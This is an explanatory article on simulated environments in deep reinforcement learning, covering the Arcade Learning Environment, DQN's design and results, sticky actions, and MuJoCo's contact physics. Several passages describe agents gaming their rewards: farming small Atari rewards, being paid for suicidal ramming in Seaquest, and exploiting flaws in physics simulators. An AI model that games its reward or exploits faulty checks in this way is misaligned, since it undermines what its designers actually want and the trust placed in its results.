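# Simulated environments and the deep reinforcement learning results that followed them

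## What a simulated environment is and why deep reinforcement learning needs one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with multi-layer neural networks. It became widely known in the 2010s through programs that learned to play Atari console games, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and through simulated bodies that learned to walk. All of this learning took place in software. The software for Go is simple because the rules fit on a page. For a commercial video game or a simulated body, developers first had to build a software world or give the learning program access to an existing one. Developers are now building similar worlds for agents based on language models.

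### The basic terms

The learning program is the agent, and the environment is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a single game. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy earns a large total reward over the episode, which is harder than earning a large reward on the next step, because an action may affect the reward only hundreds of steps later.

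Liu and David (2026) use a small example called Burning Forest in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*. A fire engine crosses a grid of 16 tiles from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, one tile per action. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode. Driving onto a burning tile deducts 1 point and also ends the episode. Each vegetation tile deducts 0.1 points, and the first visit to a water source earns 1 point.

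Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, define it as a tuple (S, A, p, r):

- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent, here the four directions.
- p gives the transition probabilities: p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
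- r is the reward function: r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any history that affects them. Burning Forest gives a reward only on the first visit to the water, so the state must record whether the fire engine has already been there as well as its current position.

The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Many algorithms learn it indirectly by estimating the action value q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value.

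The agent often cannot see the full state, so the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the environment's hidden state from the observation the agent receives. A single Atari frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so researchers commonly give the agent the last four frames together. A partially observable Markov decision process formalizes this distinction by adding a set of possible observations and a function from states to observations.

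A table of action values is enough for 16 tiles, but no table could cover every possible Atari screen, which has 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colors. Researchers used to handle this by designing features by hand. One scheme tested in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) divided the screen into 224 blocks and recorded which colors appeared in each. That gave 28,672 yes-or-no features, and the agent estimated action values as a weighted sum of them. "Deep" refers to the neural network that replaces this step and learns its own features from the raw pixels, as in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Machado and colleagues point out that the researcher then no longer needs good features but needs a network architecture and an algorithm that work.

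### Learning without a dataset

Most machine learning starts from a dataset. To train an image classifier, researchers collect and label pictures, and can then use the same files for years. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that reinforcement learning has no such database of labeled examples; the agent instead gets a new state and a reward after each action. Its choices therefore determine what data it sees. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) call this influence a unique property of reinforcement learning in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

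The environment plays the role that a dataset plays in other kinds of machine learning, but it also has to respond to the agent's own actions. A recording of an expert playing tennis shows the results of the expert's strokes, but not what would have followed from a beginner's. A learning agent is a beginner for a long time, and it needs to find out what its own bad actions lead to. As its policy improves, it reaches new situations and needs responses there too. Researchers also train agents on stored logs, which is called offline reinforcement learning, but a person or program had to generate those logs by acting.

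The real world could in principle supply the responses, but it rarely does because automated systems that act in it are often fragile, slow or costly, as Dorner (2021) explains in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. A simulated robot can fall over a million times, and the only cost is electricity.

### Engine, interface and task layer

An environment has three parts. The first is the engine, the software that computes what happens next. In the Atari 2600 game Tennis, the engine is the original cartridge program, running in an emulator that imitates the console's hardware. The second is the interface, the code through which a learning program reads the engine's state and sends it actions. For Atari games, the interface sends the engine one of 18 joystick and button combinations and returns either the screen or the console's 128 bytes of memory.

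The task layer defines the reward and when an episode starts and ends. The cartridge displays a score but provides no reward signal, so someone has to write code that finds the score, gives the agent each change in it as reward, and detects the end of the game. Tennis also needs a time limit, because a player who never serves can keep the game going forever. Bellemare and colleagues set one, but their learning agents still did worse at Tennis than a policy of doing nothing, which loses no points.

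Researchers can usually reuse an engine that somebody made for another purpose, most often entertainment, but they usually have to write the interface and the task layer themselves. For Atari, Bellemare and colleagues built these two layers on top of an existing open-source emulator called Stella. Liu and David divide environments in nearly the same way, into a simulator, an adapter that translates between simulator and agent, and a core that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. The division matters when estimating how much work an environment took, because researchers who can use a game as it is don't have to repeat the years of work a studio may have put into it.

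### The arithmetic of experience

Deep reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience. The best-known early agent, DQN, trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game for its 2015 results. (Some papers give 50 million. *MinAtar* (2019) explains that this number leaves out the frames DQN skipped by repeating each chosen action for four frames.) The console shows 60 frames a second, so 200 million frames are 38.6 days of continuous play. The Atari emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, which reduces the time to 9.3 hours.

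Training took longer than that. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists 9.5 days per game on one graphics processor (GPU), while Nair and colleagues give 12 to 14 days. Even at 9.5 days, an emulator running at top speed would account for only about 4 percent of the time. Most of the rest presumably went to choosing actions with the neural network and training it on the results. The environment's share was also small in a measurement from *MinAtar*, though for much simpler games. It took 0.03 milliseconds per frame, out of about 5 for the whole program on a GPU.

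A faster emulator would therefore have done little for DQN, but an engine tied to real time would have been a serious obstacle, because one copy would have needed 38.6 days for each game. In *Human-Level Control Without Server-Grade Hardware*, Daley and Amato (2021) count about 5.2 years of play across the 49 games used to train DQN.

Later agents used far more frames. The table's frame counts and training times come from Dorner, and the two middle columns are calculated by division. DeepMind developed DQN and its successors Ape-X, R2D2 and MuZero.

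| Agent | Frames per game | Play at 60 frames a second | One emulator at 6,000 frames a second | Actual training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 38.6 days | 9.3 hours | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X (2018) | 22.8 billion | 12 years | 44 days | 5 days |
| R2D2 (2018) | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 72 days | 5 days |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 39 days | 12 hours |

Starting with Ape-X, training took less time than a single emulator running at full speed would have needed to generate the same number of frames. This was possible only because many emulators ran at once. Ape-X used 360, each producing about 139 frames per second, for a total of about 50,000 frames per second.

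### What learning demands of an engine

A game engine made for human players may be a poor fit for deep reinforcement learning, which needs an engine that runs faster than real time and preferably headless, meaning without drawing a picture or playing sound. The useful measure of speed is throughput, the number of environment steps computed per second, on one machine or across many.

The environment also has to restart on command, because experiments can require too many restarts for a person to do by hand. In their first Atari benchmarks, Bellemare and colleagues ran 5,500 episodes per trial and 30 trials per game, or 165,000 restarts for each learning method on each game.

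Many copies of the environment must be able to run side by side, which is easy for a small emulator and harder for a large modern game that needs a graphics card and an online account. Running them in parallel also adds overhead. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Gymnasium* that, on a simple pole-balancing task, giving each copy its own process was slower than running the copies one after another.

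Finally, a program must be able to read the score, and the score should reward what the researchers want. Machado and colleagues note that in some Atari games an agent can raise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the point of the game.

How fast an environment needs to be depends on the rest of the system. Learning hardware has become so fast that Atari emulation, which added little to training time in 2015, is now a bottleneck, according to Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) in *JAXtari*. They rewrote Atari games to run on a GPU, where an agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour. For the strategy game Generals.io, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a rewrite raised speed from 8,800 frames a second to 684,000 on the same processor, and to 42.8 million on one GPU.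 But a rewrite gives up the main advantage of using an existing game, which is that the engine is already built. *Octax* (2025), which describes another set of GPU-based games, notes that moving environments to GPUs can take substantial engineering for each one.

### Serial work, person-time and calendar time

A serial step cannot begin until an earlier step has finished. Parallel steps can run at the same time, so adding workers or machines shortens the total time.

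The original DQN training loop is serial. The agent takes a few actions, updates its network, and then uses the updated network to choose the next few actions. The processor that runs the game is therefore idle during the update, and the GPU is idle during much of the play. Daley and Amato removed this dependence by choosing actions with a slightly older copy of the network, which DQN already keeps, so that playing and learning could overlap. They also ran several copies of the game at once. Together, these changes cut a 200-million-frame run from 25 hours to 9 on a desktop computer.

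The same distinction applies to the people who build an environment, where three quantities are easily confused. Person-time is the total time everyone spends working. Calendar time is the time from start to finish, including weeks when nothing happens. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum calendar time, however many people do the work.

A two-year gap between a project's start and its release is weak evidence that it took two years of labor. In an invented example, one programmer writes an interface in six weeks, then adds a task layer to each of fifty games, at one working day per game. Training all the games at once takes another two weeks. Working alone, the programmer finishes in 18 weeks, 16 of which are person-time. If nine colleagues help with the task layers, that stage shrinks from ten weeks to one and the calendar time falls to nine weeks, but the person-time is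 still 16 weeks. Even a thousand colleagues could not bring the calendar time below eight weeks and a day, because the interface, at least one day of task-layer work and the training must happen in sequence. If the programmer can spend only half of each week on the interface, the calendar time grows by six weeks although the work is the same.

The first question about the environments behind the famous results is how much person-time they took to build, and how much of that work had to be done in sequence. The second is whether building them delayed the results. Lags provide evidence on the second question. An environment's lag is the calendar time from its first usable version to its landmark result, the published result for which it is best known. The algorithm's lag runs from its own first usable version to the same result. If an environment was usable for years before the result, something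 else was missing. If the algorithm was older than the environment and the result came soon after the environment became usable, the environment is the more likely cause of the delay. A short lag is not conclusive, though, since a team may start building an environment precisely because it thinks its algorithm is ready.

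## The Arcade Learning Environment and the Atari results

Yavar Naddaf, a master's student at the University of Alberta, wrote the software that first connected a large set of Atari games to learning programs. It became known as the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, and DeepMind's DQN learned to play in it about three years later. Naddaf could do this as part of a degree because game companies had written the games decades earlier and volunteers had written a free emulator that ran them.

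### The console and the emulator

Atari released the 2600 in 1977 and shipped more than 25 million units. The console has a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes of working memory and no frame buffer, the memory in which later machines assemble a picture before showing it. A cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button pressed, which gives the 18 actions.

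These limits suited researchers because a modern computer can emulate such a slow machine many times faster than real time, and the pictures are simple enough for a program to analyze. Bellemare and colleagues count over 500 original games, which vary widely and include shooters, sports games, puzzles and adventures. They add that independent developers made the games, so researchers could not have designed them to favor a particular algorithm.

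According to the project's description on TechSpot, Bradford W. Mott wrote the emulator, Stella, for Linux, and others later ported it to Windows, MacOS, DOS and several other systems. Its license, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone modify the code and redistribute it on the same terms. Naddaf needed to modify the code because Stella was made for people at a keyboard and had no interface for a learning program.

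### Building the interface and the task layer

In *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games*, Naddaf (2010) set out to build agents that could play any Atari 2600 game without game-specific knowledge. Testing five such agents on 54 games required a common way to run them all, which Naddaf called the Atari 2600 Learning Environment. It was later renamed the Arcade Learning Environment.

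Naddaf built the interface first, separating Stella's emulation core from its graphics and sound code so that the emulator could run without a display on a computer cluster with few other libraries installed. It reached 2,000 frames a second, about 33 times the speed of the console. Stella could also save and restore a game by copying its memory, which let Naddaf's search programs try an action, check the result and go back.

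The task layer had to be written separately for each game. The location of the score in the console's 128 bytes of memory differs between games, and Naddaf had to find it by hand. The program usually detected the end of an episode by checking how many lives the player had left.

Seaquest shows what this involved. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines for 20 points each, and picks up divers. The submarine must surface for oxygen before its tank runs out, and it explodes if it surfaces with no diver on board. Surfacing with six divers earns 1,000 points. If score(t) and lives(t) are the values in memory after frame t, the two rules are:

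- reward(t) = score(t) − score(t − 1)
- the episode ends at frame t if lives(t) < lives(t − 1)

If the score is 340 and a torpedo hits a shark, the score becomes 360 and the agent receives a reward of 20. Picking up a diver leaves the score unchanged, so the reward is 0, and the agent has to discover for itself that it needs divers to get more oxygen. The game also gives a player 20 points for ramming an enemy submarine, even though the collision kills the player, so the agent is rewarded for that too.

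Other games needed variations. In Boxing the opponent also scores, so Naddaf subtracted the opponent's points from the player's. The lives counter caused another problem because it drops only some time after the character dies. In Beam Rider the delay is 242 frames, about four seconds, so a search program that looks less far ahead can't detect that a move is fatal. Naddaf found that the better of two search methods did worse in games with longer delays. Stella, the engine, also had faults. When it ran Space Invaders, the aliens' bullets often vanished from the screen for several seconds.

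The interface had to be built first, because nothing could run without it, but the per-game work could have been split among many people. Bellemare and colleagues later described adding a game as relatively straightforward, because a programmer writes one class containing its reward and termination functions. Naddaf thanks a colleague for late-night discussions over "the last two years". That period also had to cover three learning agents, two search agents and their evaluation, so the environment must have taken one student well under two years.

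Naddaf released the code as open source, and people outside Alberta soon used it. A student at the University of Texas switched to Atari games in June 2011 after reading Naddaf's thesis, according to the student's research notebook, *Atari Video Game Learning* (2010). A month later the student had rewritten a planning program in C++ to make it run faster and work better with ALE. The first usable version dates from 2010, although most researchers cite the later paper.

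That paper, by Marc Bellemare, Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling, appeared as a preprint in 2012 and in a journal in 2013. By then ALE ran at up to 6,000 frames a second and programs in several languages could use it. Bowling, who had supervised Naddaf, recalled his aim for ALE in *The Untold Story of the Atari Benchmark* (2024), a podcast announcement from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii): "I just wanted to do RL research with this." Three other researchers, including Matthew Hausknecht and Erik Talvitie, helped debug the code, according to the acknowledgements, which Amii reproduced.

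### The first scores

Naddaf had tuned the agents on four games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. Bellemare and colleagues kept this design and added Beam Rider as a fifth training game. The aim was to show that a method worked on games it had not been tuned for. In his doctoral thesis, *Fast, Scalable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensional Domains*, Marc Bellemare (Gendron-Bellemare, 2013) credits Naddaf with that aim.

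The first learning agents used an algorithm called Sarsa with features designed by hand. It estimates each action value q(s, a) as a weighted sum of the features. After every step it computes an error,

δ = r + γ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received and a′ is the action the agent takes next. It then shifts the weights to make the error smaller. If a move turns out better than the agent had estimated, the features present at that moment gain weight.

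Bellemare and colleagues tried five sets of features. One was the color-block scheme described earlier, and a second added pairs of those features. The others came from detected objects, from random projections that give similar screens similar codes, and from the bits of the console's memory. The memory features had done best in Naddaf's tests, which Naddaf suggested was because memory contains everything relevant about the state. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that the memory features did no better in their later experiments than features taken from the screen.

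The paper also tested two search methods, which don't learn. They use the emulator to simulate the results of different actions and then choose the most promising action. Breadth-first search tries every sequence of actions up to a limit. UCT runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well so far.

| Game | Random play | Best Sarsa agent | Breadth-first search | UCT | Human beginner |
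|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 987 | 2,136 | 290,700 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 665 | 288 | 5,132 | 156 |
| Boxing | −1 | 44 | 100 | 100 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,459 | 1,324 | 12,860 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 3,365 | 0 | 22,610 | 820 |

Learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random play or repeating one action, in 40 of the 55 games. One such baseline, which repeated a single action throughout Seaquest, scored 160, slightly more than the human beginner. Search did better than both the learners and the baselines in 49 games, but it had a perfect simulator, which no player at a real console has. It also took around 15 seconds per decision, so a five-minute game of 3,600 decisions could take 15 hours.

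ALE was public and had baseline scores before DQN appeared, and those scores left much room for improvement. Gendron-Bellemare used ALE to develop better features, including a method that learned which parts of the screen the player controls. That raised the Seaquest score from 665 to 723.

### How the games reached DeepMind

Anyone could download ALE, but DeepMind, then a little-known London startup, also employed several people who had studied in Alberta. Hemmadi (2025), in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*, reports that David Silver did a doctorate there under Richard Sutton, one of the field's leading figures. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the DQN work, did a master's degree at Alberta before studying neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. Bellemare joined DeepMind in September 2013, three months before the first DQN paper. Hemmadi credits Bellemare with a key role in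 the Atari project, though the 2013 paper does not list Bellemare as an author.

### DQN step by step

DQN, short for Deep Q-Network, uses a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect patterns wherever they occur. The version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* has 16 filters in its first layer and 32 in its second, followed by a layer of 256 units and one output for each action. A single pass through the network therefore gives the values of all the actions.

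Training repeats the following loop:

1. The program takes the last four frames the agent has seen, converts them to gray, and shrinks and crops them from 160 by 210 pixels to 84 by 84.
2. The network estimates a value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it acts at random. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
3. The emulator repeats the chosen action for four frames and returns the new screen and the change in score. The program reduces the reward to 1 if it is positive and to −1 if it is negative.
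4. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory that covers the latest million frames.
5. It draws 32 stored transitions at random and adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to their targets.

For a transition from state s to state s′, the target is

y = r + γ max q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′. If the episode has ended, y is just r. The program changes the weights to reduce the squared error (y − q(s, a))². This is Q-learning. Sarsa's error uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action according to the current estimates, even if the agent did something else. That matters for step 5, because an older version of the agent generated most of the stored transitions.

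Drawing transitions at random is called experience replay, and it addresses two problems with learning while playing. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order repeats almost the same example. The agent's choices also skew its data. If it prefers to move left, most new frames will come from the left side of the screen, and the network may develop a stronger preference for moving left or become unstable. Mixing old and new transitions reduces both problems and lets the program use each transition several times. Switching replay off caused a severe drop in performance, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

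The targets are another source of instability because they depend on the network's own estimates. Every adjustment to the network also moves the values it is trained to match. The 2015 version of DQN computes the targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which the program updates less often. The targets stay fixed between these updates, so the main network can get closer to them.

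Clipping the rewards lets the same learning settings work in games with very different scoring, but it discards information about the rewards' relative size. In Seaquest, surfacing with six divers is worth 50 times as much as shooting a shark, though after clipping both count as 1.

### The 2013 and 2015 results

The 2013 agent trained for 10 million frames on each of seven games, using the same network and, with one exception, the same settings. It acted on every fourth frame in six of the games but on every third in Space Invaders, because the longer interval made the blinking lasers invisible. The middle column in this table gives the results of the better of two earlier agents that used linear methods.

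| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear agent | DQN (2013) | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN scored at least twice as much as the earlier agents in every game and beat the human expert in three. It was furthest behind the human in Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The researchers attributed this to those games requiring strategies that play out over a long time.

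For the 2015 results DeepMind used a larger network, 200 million frames per game and 49 games. Machado and colleagues describe DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of Atari games. DeepMind measured this with a normalized score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 percent and the human tester scores 100. The formula gives DQN about 560 percent in Breakout and 6 percent in Seaquest when applied to the 2013 table. An average over many games can therefore look superhuman when the agent is far ahead of the tester in a few of them and well behind in others.

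The comparison with people also depends on who the human is. In Seaquest, the beginner tested by Bellemare and colleagues scored 156, while DeepMind's expert scored 28,010, about 180 times as much. DQN scored 1,705, far more than the beginner but far less than the expert. The 2013 paper gives its human figure as the median after around two hours of play on each game. A researcher co-advised by Bellemare said on the podcast TalkRL that, according to Bellemare, the procedure behind DeepMind's early human scores was not necessarily as clean as the papers suggest. DQN's improvement over earlier programs is better supported than the comparison with people because it doesn't depend on the human scores.

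### Repairs after release

ALE quickly became popular, and hundreds of papers had used it by 2017. Heavy use revealed that an agent could get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of actions and repeating it without looking at the screen. This weakness arose because the Atari 2600 has no source of randomness and ALE started every game from the same state, so the same actions always produced the same result. Researchers call such a memorized sequence an open-loop policy, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what it observes.

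Machado and colleagues showed how serious the problem was by testing the Brute, a program designed to exploit determinism. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. Under an earlier protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each frame, with probability 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. The average delay is only a third of a frame, which barely affects an agent that watches the game, but the timing of a memorized sequence soon goes wrong. Machado and colleagues trained agents for 50 million frames with and without the change:

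| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed while DQN's hardly changed, so DQN had not simply memorized its games. The fix was also easy to make, since it changed only the ALE framework and not the emulator.

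Researchers had already tried other fixes. DeepMind began each test game with a random number of frames in which the agent did nothing, but this has no effect in Freeway, and other games remain deterministic after the start. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds randomness throughout the game, but in Q\*bert one wrong hop can send the character off the edge of a pyramid, so even a good agent can fail. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can cancel its last move and will probably stop in time.

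A second group of problems came from how researchers ran and reported their experiments. Some tuned their settings on all the games, which defeated the purpose of separate training and test games. Some measured training in episodes and others in frames, although in many games a better player's episodes last longer, so it gets more practice from the same number of episodes. DeepMind reported the best policy found at any point during training, which can hide instability. In Centipede, for example, a Sarsa agent with newer hand-made features reached a high score early in training, but its scores later fell. Machado and colleagues recommended that researchers count all frames, including skipped ones, and report average scores at fixed points in training.

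Researchers have never settled on one rule for ending an episode. Naddaf ended it when the player lost a life, while Bellemare and colleagues ended it only when the game was over. DeepMind then went back to ending episodes at the loss of a life during training, and Machado and colleagues recommended waiting until the game was over. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that popular software libraries still use different rules. Losing a life ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but not in Gymnasium or Dopamine. Papers that name the same game and algorithm can therefore describe different experiments, and Castro showed experimentally that this setting alone can change DQN's reported performance considerably.

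### What researchers use Atari for now

A few games remained difficult for years. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a point, Naddaf's learning agents all scored zero. Plaat recounts that in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 succeeded in all 57 games of a widely used set, using a meta-controller that adapted how the agent learned in different games. High scores on the full suite have since become a less interesting goal, and Castro reports a general sense that the benchmark is saturated.

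Researchers then turned to how much practice an agent needs. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, the game programmer John Carmack remarks that an agent that matches a graduate student who has played for about an hour is less impressive when it has had the usual 200 million frames, which is over a month of play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames, which is just under two hours of play. By 2023 an agent had exceeded the human scores even under this limit.

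Castro argues that researchers should now use ALE to find out why algorithms behave as they do. The games are familiar, many earlier results exist for comparison, and an experimenter can change one setting at a time. Castro did this with DQN and found that performance depends strongly on how many frames the agent skips and how many it sees at once. Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and found that the choice of games could change which agent performed better.

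ALE continues to change. Machado and colleagues' version added the alternative game modes and difficulty levels found on many of the original cartridges, so researchers can test an agent on variations of a game it was trained on. In 2024 Farebrother and Castro added continuous joystick control. Others have rebuilt the games to run faster, including Delfosse and colleagues, whose *JAXtari* (2026) runs them on GPUs.

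## MuJoCo and the learning of simulated movement

Naddaf could build the Atari environment on an existing engine, but researchers who wanted simulated bodies to learn to walk needed a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move when forces act on them. Around 2010, the available engines either came from the games industry or handled robot joints well but left out contact with the ground. Emanuel Todorov's laboratory at the University of Washington wrote its own, MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Several of the best-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms had their first successes on it.

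### What the engine computes

A simulated body consists of rigid parts linked by joints. Game engines usually store each part's position and orientation separately, which takes six numbers per part, and apply forces to hold the joints together. MuJoCo stores the joint angles instead. A flat chain of five links on five hinges needs five numbers rather than 30, and its joints can't separate because every set of angles describes a connected chain.

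At each time step, typically a few thousandths of a second, the engine works out from the angles where every part is and which parts touch. It then solves the equation of motion, which appears in MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the software's documentation, as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf.

- M is the inertia matrix, which describes how strongly the body resists acceleration at each joint.
- v holds the joint velocities and v̇ the accelerations.
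- c contains gravity and the forces that arise from rotation.
- τ contains the applied forces, including the motor torques. The agent's action enters here.
- f contains the contact forces, along with others that enforce limits, such as a knee that can't bend backward. The matrix Jᵀ converts them into forces at the joints.

At the start of a step, the engine can calculate everything except f and v̇. Once it has f, it calculates the accelerations directly and uses them to update the velocities and angles.

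### Why contact is the hard part

A floor pushes on a foot only while they touch, and it never pulls. The strength of the push also limits the friction. When a robot stands on two feet, the load on each depends on the load on the other, so the physics engine has to compute all the contact forces together.

One older method treats each contact as a stiff spring with a damper. It calculates the force from the depth and speed of penetration alone and ignores the other forces on the body. This introduces an error at every step, which the spring must correct, and the simulation easily becomes unstable unless the steps are very short. Another method treats surfaces as perfectly hard, so two surfaces can be moving apart or pressing on each other, but not both. With friction, finding forces that obey this rule is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case quickly.

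MuJoCo relaxes the rule by letting surfaces sink into each other slightly. The contact forces then become the solution of a convex optimization problem. Its cost function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so a solver can keep moving downhill without getting stuck in the wrong place. The engine chooses the f that minimizes

½ fᵀ(A + R)f + fᵀ(a_free − a_ref),

considering only forces that a contact can exert. A gives the acceleration that each unit of contact force produces at the contact points. a_free is the acceleration there without any contact force, and a_ref is a target acceleration that would bring the surfaces back to just touching. R makes the contact soft: the larger it is, the further the result may fall short of the target.

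Suppose a 2-kilogram block lands on a floor, with gravity rounded to 10 m/s². At one moment the block is 1 millimeter deep in the floor and still moving down at 0.1 m/s. Taking up as positive, a_free is −10. The target follows a spring-and-damper rule, with a damping of 100 and a stiffness of 2,500 in this example:

a_ref = 100 × 0.1 + 2,500 × 0.001 = 12.5 m/s².

One newton accelerates the block by 0.5 m/s², so A = 0.5. The user sets the softness through a number d between 0 and 1, and R = A(1 − d)/d. With d = 0.9, R is about 0.056. The lowest point of the bowl is at

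f = (a_ref − a_free) / (A + R) = 22.5 / 0.556 ≈ 40.5 newtons.

The block therefore accelerates upward at −10 + 0.5 × 40.5 = 10.25 m/s², a little less than the target. In a 2-millisecond step, its downward speed falls from 0.1 to about 0.08 m/s. As the calculation repeats, the block comes to rest 0.44 millimeters deep, where the 20-newton force balances its weight.

If the block were instead moving upward at 0.3 m/s while still 1 millimeter into the floor, the formula would give −31.5 newtons. That would mean the floor was pulling on the block, which the problem doesn't allow, so the engine sets the force to zero. A hopping leg needs the same calculation, but with sideways friction at the foot and an inertia matrix that changes as the knee bends.

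### An engine for planning

The University of Washington project page for MuJoCo, *Modeling and Simulation of Multi-Joint Dynamics with Contact*, describes it as an engine for model-based control, in which a controller simulates possible movements before choosing one, much as Naddaf's search programs tried out moves in the emulator. Todorov's group did not write it for deep learning. Tassa, Erez and Todorov, in *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, used it to make a simulated humanoid get up from any position. Their planner ran about seven times slower than real time on a standard PC. Such a planner simulates many possible futures for every movement, so a faster engine lets it plan further ahead or consider more options.

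The same three people presented the engine at a robotics conference in October 2012, in *MuJoCo* (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012). They had already been using it for some time. In a 2015 paper they mention five years of development and extensive use, which puts the start at about 2010. They were also building controllers and publishing on other subjects in those years, so the engine took less than five years of their combined full-time work. Much of the work probably had to be done in sequence, though, because the group needed a workable theory of contact before anyone could write a fast solver for it.

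Erez, Tassa and Todorov's 2015 paper, *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, compares MuJoCo with four engines used in games and robotics. All five simulated the same four systems on the same processor: a robotic hand and arm grasping an object, a humanoid falling to the floor, the five-link chain, and 27 loose capsules dropping in a heap. The table gives speeds in thousands of simulation steps per second and, in the last column, the longest time step at which the hand still held its object.

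| Engine | Grasping hand | Humanoid | Chain | 27 capsules | Longest step for grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 6.5 | 14.5 | 243.2 | 3.6 | 16 ms |
| ODE | 6.0 | 9.1 | 36.0 | 23.7 | 0.25 ms |
| PhysX | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2 ms |
| Bullet | 2.9 | 4.8 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.03 ms |
| Havok | 3.7 | 5.0 | 23.8 | 6.2 | not tested |

MuJoCo was fastest on the three jointed systems and slowest on the capsules, which have no joints and so don't benefit from joint coordinates. The last column matters more than the raw speeds. Multiplying the longest usable step by the number of steps per second gives the simulation speed relative to real time. For the grasp, MuJoCo ran at about 100 times real time, PhysX at 6 times, ODE at 1.5 times, and Bullet at about a tenth of real time.

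The developers ran these tests on their own product, as they acknowledge, and they chose systems that resemble the robots they had designed it for. Their accuracy test compared each engine only with itself running at a much shorter time step, so it can't show whether a real hand would have held the object.

Still, there is other evidence that existing engines were hard to use for robots. Erez and colleagues describe an experienced, well-funded team that simulated a humanoid in ODE during a nine-month robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The simulation was "borderline usable" for at least six of those months.

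### Agents that exploit bad physics

The physics in a game engine only has to look right to a player, so its developers may trade accuracy for stability. Havok and PhysX left out the Coriolis forces that arise in rotating bodies. Other engines change velocities directly when a simulation is about to become unstable.

Such shortcuts are a particular problem for learning. *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) credits the artist and researcher Karl Sims with first observing that an optimizing agent quickly finds and exploits departures from real physics. If striking the floor a certain way gave a simulated leg free energy, an agent rewarded for speed would have an incentive to learn that strike instead of a normal gait. The Atari agents that collected points while ignoring the purpose of the game did something similar, but they exploited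 a mistake in the task layer rather than the physics engine.

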